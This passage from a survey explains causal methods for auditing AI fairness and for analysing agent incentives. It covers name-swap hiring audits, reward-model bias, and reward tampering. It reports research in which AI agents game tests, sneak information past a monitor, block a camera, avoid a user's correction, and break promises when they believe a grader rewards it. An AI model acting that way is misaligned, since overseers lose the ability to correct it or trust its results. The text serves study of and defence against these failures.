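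*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) tries to avoid the problem by keeping a person's race as it is. It considers what other background circumstances would have led to a different outcome for that person, and compares these opportunities between people. In the paper's test on the law school data, the circumstances are the hidden factors behind GPA and LSAT scores. The analyst still needs a causal model to define these factors.

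### FairPFN and the missing graph

Robertson and colleagues designed FairPFN, described in the previous section, so that users do not have to supply a causal graph. They compared it on 600 synthetic datasets with other methods, some of which had access to the true causal quantities. In 40% of the datasets, no competing method did better on either fairness or accuracy without doing worse on the other. On the law school data and a census dataset used to predict income, FairPFN's accuracy was close to that of an unconstrained model, and changing the attribute altered its average prediction by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change for any individual was under 0.05 in the law school data and under 0.2 in the census data. A method designed to satisfy group fairness criteria did about as badly as random guessing on this measure of individual change, which is some practical evidence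 that meeting group criteria does not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

FairPFN handles only one binary sensitive attribute, and it assumes that nothing else in the system affects that attribute. When the data violated this assumption, it behaved like an ordinary classifier and left the unfair influence in place. It also made larger errors on datasets with fewer than 250 people. In the law school test, where the task was to remove the effect of race, its predictions became more closely correlated with sex.

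The figures for real people also depend on a causal graph. To measure how far a student's prediction would move, Robertson and colleagues needed that student's counterfactual record, which they generated using an assumed causal model of the law school data. A school could run FairPFN without drawing a graph, but would need one to check whether the predictions were counterfactually fair.

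## Editing one feature of a text: tests of language models and reward models

An auditor can test how a language model reacts to one feature of a text by changing that feature, running the model again and comparing the answers. She doesn't need a causal graph of society to do this. If the model is set to give its most likely answer every time, she can observe both outcomes for the same text, such as a résumé, whereas a patient is either treated or not, so only one outcome can be observed. If the model's answers vary at random, she can run each version many times and compare the averages.

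Such a test measures only how the model responds to the edit. Like changing the race field in an applicant's record, it misses whatever else in the text would have been different if the person had belonged to another group.

### Swapping names

The method comes from labour economics. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés names typical of White Americans and the other half names typical of Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the first group and 6.45% of the second. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding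 ones.

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, applied the idea to users of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which can store a user's name. They took the first messages of real conversations and had six OpenAI models answer them, varying the user's name. They then used GPT-4o, one of the six, to judge whether the difference between two answers fitted a harmful stereotype.

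Some differences that look like stereotypes are due to chance. Suppose a user asks for ideas for an "ECE" project, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another 25% the reverse will happen. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first, which here gives zero.

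For gender, this net rate was below 0.1% in every model on a random sample of English messages. It was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and stayed below 1% for the others. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. The findings on race are less certain because GPT-4o's ratings agreed less with human ratings. The correlation between the two was 0.86 for gender stereotypes but 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names.

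In GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were about twice as common when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written. This may be because the profile is introduced with a message that it is irrelevant to 99% of requests. Eloundou and colleagues replayed only the first message of each conversation, since a different reply could change what the user writes next. Their figures therefore leave out any differences that build up over a conversation.

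### Hiring audits

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model decided whether to invite each candidate in 24,024 pairs to a phone interview. The candidates in a pair were identical except for their names. GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training reversed the bias, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of how that generation behaved.

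The paired design also shows effects on individual candidates, which a hospital trial cannot do. Llama 3.1 8B had a net gap of 3 points, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Many applicants would have had a different result under another name, though most of these differences cancel out in the average.

The size of the effect can depend on details unrelated to the candidate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and found almost no gap with short prompts. They then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These disappeared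 when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but a gap returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

All the gaps that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description, a possible cause of the gaps, made little difference. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

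Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They tested five newer models on job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black- and White-sounding names was 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero. But their prompts were minimal, so we don't know from this result whether these models would stay neutral after reading a page about company culture.

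Language models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models always ranked them as tied. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The ties are hard to interpret because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models seldom described as a test. In those rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was comparable to or larger than any effect of the name.

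An experiment can still be confounded. In one check of whether rewording the instructions mattered, Vohra and Ravikiran seemed to find a penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale for Black-sounding names. But those names were on weaker applications in that part of the data, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

A model may also influence hiring without making the decision. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under different names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording varied slightly, mostly in extreme cases. This variation made another model's simulated hiring decisions, based on the summaries, less stable without consistently favouring one group. An audit of average differences alone could miss this.

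### What a name stands for

Swapping names avoids the dispute about whether race can be a cause, because the experimenter changes only the name. But a name can also suggest a person's class, age or religion, so attributing the effect to race requires further evidence.

Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for signs that employers were reacting to class. They used birth records and found little relationship between a first name's callback rate and how educated the mothers of children with that name were. A better address also helped Black-sounding names no more than White-sounding ones, although it might have helped them more if the names mainly signalled poverty. This is reasonable evidence about employers in 2001 and 2002, but language models may associate other things with the same names. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from class.

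Other signals of race have the same problem. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni group, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, but the colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus. To test whether race was responsible, they suppressed the models' internal signals for race, which they had located using a separate set of texts. This intervention, which isn't possible with a human employer, shrank the gap substantially.

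People also reveal their background through what they write. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other work in which the prose of anonymised résumés revealed the candidates' demographic group. A chatbot could answer Emily and Lakisha identically whenever they send the same message, and still serve one group worse because its members tend to phrase their questions differently.

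The evidence from name swaps is also mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which several models gave lower scores to Black men's names, the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found. Each experiment measures the effect only for the models, names and prompts it used, so an employer with a different prompt would need to run its own.

### When long answers score higher

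Auditors can test reward models in the same way. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. It gives each answer a score s, and training adjusts the scores to fit

P(people prefer answer 1) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly, so the language model can pick up the reward model's mistakes. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, list length, formatting and flattery among the features that reward models can mistake for quality.

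A reward model can give long answers higher average scores than short ones even if length has no effect on the score. Suppose it gives every correct answer 10 points and every wrong answer 4, regardless of length. If 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct, long answers average 8.8 points and short ones 6.4, a 2.4-point difference due entirely to correctness.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of a feature as the average change in score when that feature changes and the rest of the answer stays the same. An obvious way to measure this is to have a language model rewrite each answer with only that feature changed. But language models tend to make other corrections as they rewrite. If they also fix spelling, the change in score includes the effect of better spelling.

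To solve this, Reber and colleagues rewrite the answer to change the feature, rewrite it again to restore the feature, and compare the two rewrites. Both have been tidied up, so the effect of the tidying cancels out. In one test, they measured whether starting a film review with a vowel changed a reward model's score, which it should not. They had added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews received the following scores.

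| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from one rewrite became less accurate across the whole set of reviews, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

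The proof that this works assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the rest of the answer. The first assumption could easily fail for length. A model may add useful facts when asked to lengthen an answer and cut them when asked to shorten it. The comparison would then measure the value of those facts as well as the length. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly determines which feature is measured.

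They applied the method to several leading reward models. The estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the simple differences in average score, while the estimated effect of positive sentiment was larger than the simple difference. They conclude that the reported bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. One of the models had been designed to correct several supposed biases in another, including a preference for length. By their estimate, the corrected model had improved less than it seemed, and it may have started to penalise complexity. They did not report an effect for flattery.

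### Training on edited answers

Srivastava and colleagues use edited answers to train a reward model rather than to test one. Their method, Crome, starts with a question and two answers that people have compared, and adds two kinds of training examples.

For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that should matter for the question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The second kind pairs two answers with an unrelated question. Two answers about baking bread are equally useless to someone asking how to mend a bicycle tyre, so the reward model learns to score them equally, however different their length or style. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the training penalty is

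−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

For two answers labelled as a tie, the loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the reward model scores them equally, and rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by 2 points. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance. However, the reward model might learn to ignore length only when an answer is off topic.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions but does not edit answers. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. "Pairwise" models compare two answers directly, and "separate" models score each answer alone.

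| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, separate | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, separate | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, separate | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome did best in all six rows, and its largest advantages over RRM were mostly on questions about safety and reasoning. But RRM, which doesn't edit any answers, achieved 68% to 78% of Crome's improvement over the ordinary model in four rows and about a fifth in the other two. RRM also beat Crome in three of the six comparisons on difficult chat questions.

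Part of the gain depends on the model that does the editing. Crome's lead over RRM in the first row was 5.3 points with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor and 2.6 points with the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method contributes more than the editor's knowledge.

reWordBench tests more directly whether Crome ignores irrelevant features, by changing the wording or adding irrelevant text while keeping the meaning. The pairwise version of Crome based on Gemma 2 9B did best on 21 of 23 kinds of change. It scored higher than RRM on the original texts, but its accuracy fell almost as much when they were changed, by about 20% compared with about 22%.

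A much simpler correction would be to estimate how scores rise with length and subtract the trend. In the invented example above, this would take 2.4 points off every long answer. Long and short answers would then have the same average, but a correct long answer would score 7.6 and a correct short one 10. The correction would create a bias against length in a model that had none. It would work better where length itself raises the score and is unrelated to quality. Srivastava and colleagues' benchmark comparisons don't include such a correction, so they don't show whether Crome's edited answers are worth the extra effort when length is the main concern.

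## Reward tampering and manipulation: reading an agent's incentives from a graph

An auditor can run editing tests only on a model that already exists. Designers would also like to know, before they train a system, which behaviors could benefit it. A recommender rewarded for every click might gain by showing people what they like or by changing what they like. Causal influence diagrams, the graphs with decision and utility nodes that Richens and Everitt used, can help designers distinguish these two strategies. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an information link, meaning that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

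Decision analysts drew these diagrams to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use the diagrams to predict how a system will behave if training makes it as good as possible at its objective. They define two new concepts, response incentives and instrumental control incentives, and borrow two older ones from decision analysis. They prove that, for an agent that makes a single decision, the graph alone is enough to test for each of the four concepts.

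| Concept | Question about a variable X | What to look for in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it could observe X before deciding? | An open path between X and the utility, after adding an arrow from X to the decision |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy react to changes in X? | A directed path from X to the decision, after deleting useless information links |
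| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could also set X? | A directed path from X to the utility, after the same deletion |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent's decision affect its utility by way of X? | A directed path from the decision through X to the utility |

An open path is one along which X still carries news about the utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes:

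X has no value of information if X ⊥ U | (decision, other observations)

A variable in the middle of a path closes it if the agent knows that variable, unless the arrows on both sides point into it. A path is open at a variable with both arrows pointing into it only if the agent knows that variable or one of its effects. An information link is useless if no open path connects the observation to the utility. This test for the value of information applies only to variables that the decision does not affect.

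If a test finds no path in the graph, no model with that graph has the property. If it finds a path, at least one model with that graph has the property, but the system in question may not.

### A grade predictor and race

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university wants to predict applicants' university grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school people attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grades. Gender affects none of these. The predictor's utility is its accuracy.

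Gender has no open path to accuracy, so its information link is useless. High school has an open path through education and grade. Race has no value of information, because its only route to the grade passes through high school, which is already an input to the predictor. But race has a response incentive, since a directed path runs from race through high school to the prediction. Gender has no such path once its information link is deleted, so it has no response incentive.

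Race can affect predictions without being useful to know, as an invented example shows. Suppose two racial groups are the same size, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 attend a well-funded school, while the rest attend another school. At the well-funded school, 70% of pupils get good grades, compared with 40% at the other school.

| What the predictor sees | Most accurate rule | Correct predictions |
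|---|---|---|
| School | Good grades for the well-funded school only | 65% |
| School and race | The same | 65% |
| Neither | Good grades for everyone | 55% |
| Race | Good grades for group 1 only | 59% |

Once the school is known, adding race does not make the prediction more accurate. But if an applicant from group 2 would have attended the well-funded school as a member of group 1, that applicant would also have received a more favorable prediction, which counterfactual fairness forbids. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive.

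The simplest redesign is to hide the school from the predictor. Race then has no response incentive, but accuracy falls by ten points in this example. Race also now has value of information, so if another input, such as a postcode, carried information about race, using it would make the predictor more accurate. Designers can use the test to spot that risk before they choose the inputs.

A path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. If 60% of pupils from the other school got good grades, the best rule would predict good grades for everyone, and race would have no response incentive despite the path.

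A response incentive can also be desirable. Designers usually want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button.

### A recommender and its users' opinions

In the other example, a program chooses which posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. The program has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions.

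Every variable in this graph has value of control, even the user's original opinions, which the program cannot change. The test for an instrumental control incentive excludes variables the program cannot change, because it requires a path that starts at the decision. Only the clicks and the influenced opinions lie on such a path.

Suppose a user would click on 40% of calm posts and 35% of angry ones. Angry posts make the user angrier, and an angry user clicks on 60% of angry posts. A program that maximises clicks will show angry posts. To see whether it gains by way of the user's opinions, we keep the angry posts but give the user the opinions that calm posts would have produced. The click rate falls from 60% to 35%, so there is an instrumental control incentive. The formal condition, for an alternative decision d and every optimal policy, is

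E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

where U_{X_d} is the utility if X took the value it would have had under d while everything else followed from the actual decision. The Berkeley formulas used the same device.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the program for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of the original user's preferences. The path through influenced opinions then no longer reaches the utility. In our example, calm posts score 40% and angry ones 35%, so the program shows calm posts. But if developers train the click predictor on users who have already seen many angry posts, it may predict the 60%, and the program will again do best by showing angry posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

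### Tampering with the reward

An agent can also raise its reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intended. An action can raise the observed reward along several paths:

action → state of the world → reward

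action → reward function → reward

action → sensor → observation → reward

An agent that does its task uses the path through the state of the world. An agent that rewrites the code that computes its reward uses the path through the reward function. A self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived uses the path through the sensor. In 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had altered evaluation settings.

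The paper's running example is a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user standing in the grid corrects it if the agent comes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. Everitt and colleagues work out what optimal agents of different designs would do.

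| Design | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximise observed reward | Set both rewards to +1, then collect rocks and diamonds |
| Judge the future by today's reward function, allowing for later changes to it | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| Judge the future by today's reward function, ignoring later changes to it | Accept the correction and collect diamonds |
| Treat the user's feedback as evidence of the intended reward | Visit the user as soon as possible, then collect diamonds |

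Judging the future by today's reward function cuts the arrow from the later reward function to the reward. The agent gains nothing by stepping on the tiles, since today's function will not count the extra points. But another path remains:

action → later reward function → later action → state of the world → reward

If the user corrects the reward function, the agent will later collect diamonds, which the current function scores badly. An agent that takes this into account when planning has a reason to avoid correction. Planning as though it would keep following the current function removes that reason but can waste effort, since the agent may carry rocks to the goal area and then remove them after the correction.

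Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs can inspect the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues remark that the assumption would be easy to miss without the graph.

An agent that learns the intended reward from feedback cannot change what it is trying to learn, because no arrow leads from its actions to what the user originally wanted. It still has an incentive to get information, and could do so harmfully, for example by interrogating the user forcefully. The designers also have to specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A variant does not need this specification, because it uses the reward function the user would have arrived at if the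 agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. But it may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

None of these changes protects the sensor. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera. Everitt and colleagues analyse Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. The agent can still represent the real positions of the diamonds after covering its camera, so the pictures need not increase its reward. For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent must have no incentive to change how it forms them.

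Designers can combine several of these methods. But even an agent with no incentive to tamper can do harm if its reward function is badly chosen.

### Leaving paths out of the objective

Sometimes nobody can write down a good reward for part of the world. Few people would want a company to decide which political opinions its recommender should encourage. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part "delicate" if it is also easy to manipulate. They train the agent to maximise only the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate part. To score an action a, the designer computes

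U(a, Z_ā)

where Z is the delicate state and Z_ā is the value it would have had under a default action ā. The agent can still react to changes in Z that have other causes.

In a simple test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. Under the path-specific calculation, the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

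Farquhar and colleagues also simulated recommenders with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommenders to gain by building loyalty. Three versions of the method slowed the change in preferences. They were about as accurate as ordinary training and added less than 15% to training time.

Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Removing an incentive to change something does not prevent changes that happen as a side effect. Suppose the user in the earlier example would click on 45% of angry posts from the start. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks would show angry posts and make the user angrier, even though it gained nothing from the anger. The method is safe only if the delicate state is stable,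 meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is hard to prove, and they note that several earlier proposals relied on it without saying so.

The score is also hard to estimate. Over several steps, calculating it requires the state of the rest of the world under the agent's action, to work out the reward, and under the default action, to work out how the delicate state develops. No experiment can provide both, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Guessing the delicate state, for instance by holding it at its current value, still removes the incentive if the guess does not depend on the agent's action. However, the score may then be wrong.

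### Rewarding one step at a time

Designers can use path-specific objectives only if they know which part of the world to protect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove a broader set of paths. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later cheat possible. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

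choose the a that maximises r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The overseer gives more approval to actions that seem useful for the future, so the agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later. The diagram has no path from an action through later states to the rewards that train it. The agent still has an instrumental control incentive on the approval itself, so it could gain by misleading the overseer about a single action.

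Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, giving MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards at each step. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, unseen tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code, because the reward for its tests did not depend on how easily its code later passed them.

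In another setting, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan using its rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, information about nationality still got past the monitor and into the decisions. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality in each application. This change greatly reduced that model's score but made no difference to the model trained with MONA.

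The third setting was a grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block and then pushed both into the hole, but the MONA agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, agents that looked only one step ahead did the task less reliably. Agents that looked a few steps further ahead performed well without cheating, but those that looked too far ahead cheated.

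Training with MONA usually lowers the measured reward. On the loans, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, but lower than the model that used it. That reduction was desirable, but others might not be. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method mainly for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

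Looking at what happens after an action can improve the approval, but it can also undo the protection. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model went on to make, nationality affected the decisions again. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the final result and rewards each step accordingly has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines how much approval can depend on outcomes before the protection fails, a question the original paper left open.

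MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each expected test and returned the stored answer.

### What the graph leaves out

All these analyses require someone to draw the graph. This is easier for the reward process than for law school applicants, because the designers built much of that process. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) draws a diagram for a coding agent that must decide whether to run a script, with helpfulness and safety as the utilities. It is harder to list every way a capable agent could influence the people who rate it. If the designers leave out an arrow for one of these, the test will wrongly rule out an incentive. The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is. A recommender that could gain one click in a million by changing people's opinions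 has the same diagram as one that could double its clicks that way.

The tests also describe optimal policies, and a trained system may have learned something else. In one well-known experiment, an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that, for agents already in use, an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's own decision problem. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, trained models might plausibly pursue goals close to reward rather than reward itself. Removing an incentive from the training objective takes away one reason for a model to learn a behaviour, but the model may still learn it another way.

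### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different parties prefer. They chose training over prompting because a model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or recognise that it was being tested.

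Changing one belief is not enough. If a model learns that graders reward a certain style of code and starts using it, it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G wants style f and the developer D wants the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use style f:

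rate of f (G wants f, D does not) − rate of f (D wants f, G does not)

A positive number means the model favors the grader's style. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better in itself.

To check the measure, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. The team also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

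The main experiment used four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. How they resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

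| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke fewer promises in the right-hand column, where a model that followed the leadership would have broken more. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents that favoured finishing the task didn't make it much less honest. The belief that graders reward honesty, however, made it keep nearly all its promises.

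In the 2021 paper's terms, this experiment tests whether a trained model responds to a variable, instead of deducing from a graph that an optimal one would. It needs no diagram of the training process, but Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, and their evidence about o3 comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks. On an unfamiliar model, a gap of zero could mean that the model does not care about its grader or that it never learned what the documents said. A more capable model might notice that the beliefs were planted and hide its preferences. The documents could also have been more persuasive about graders than about leadership, which would inflate every gap. That would not explain why the gap grew during training, since the early and late snapshots learned from the same documents.

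## Defining intention, deception and harm for AI systems

In the experiments, o3 sometimes promised not to use a tool and then used it. A broken promise can result from deception, forgetting or a change of mind. Likewise, a false statement that leaves someone with a false belief may be an error, a coincidence or a deception, and counting how often false statements and false beliefs occur together does not show which.

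Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that completes two sentences by flipping two coins. One coin determines whether the program writes that it will or will not trade on insider information, and the other whether it writes that it will or will not admit this. A quarter of the time, the program writes that it will trade and will not admit it, although nothing in the program depends on profit or on what a reader will believe. Weighting the coins could make this output more common without making the program deceptive.

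The program has no reason to mislead anyone. Researchers who use causal models check for such a reason by working out what a system would have done if misleading someone had not benefited it.

### A signalling game

A causal game extends a causal influence diagram to several agents by assigning each decision and each utility to one of them. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

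Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a two-player game. The signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It knows its type and either defends or retreats. The target sees this action but not the signaller's type, and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller earns 2 points if the target does not attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

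| Signaller | Defends, no attack | Retreats, attack | Retreats, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. The signaller then averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points. An honest signaller, which retreats when weak, would average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points.

### What an agent intends

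*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) had already formalized this idea in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They fix some variables at the values the agent's action would give them, then check whether an alternative action becomes at least as good. The agent intends to affect the smallest set of variables that passes this test. The set may need more than one variable. For example, if Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, he would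 still have a reason to plant it if one death were guaranteed, but not if both were.

The analyst chooses which alternatives to consider. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but he intends only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

To say which outcome the agent intends, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner pick the best one it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that the agent may have no influence over that outcome. Suppose a recommender shows addictive videos to keep a user watching, but gains most when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, it intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues therefore fix outcomes only in particular settings of the background factors. An agent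 with policy π intends the outcomes Y in the settings w if, for some alternative policy π̂,

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed in w at its values under π]

and no smaller choice of Y or w would do. Under this definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world. The graph must also contain the same kind of path as for an instrumental control incentive.

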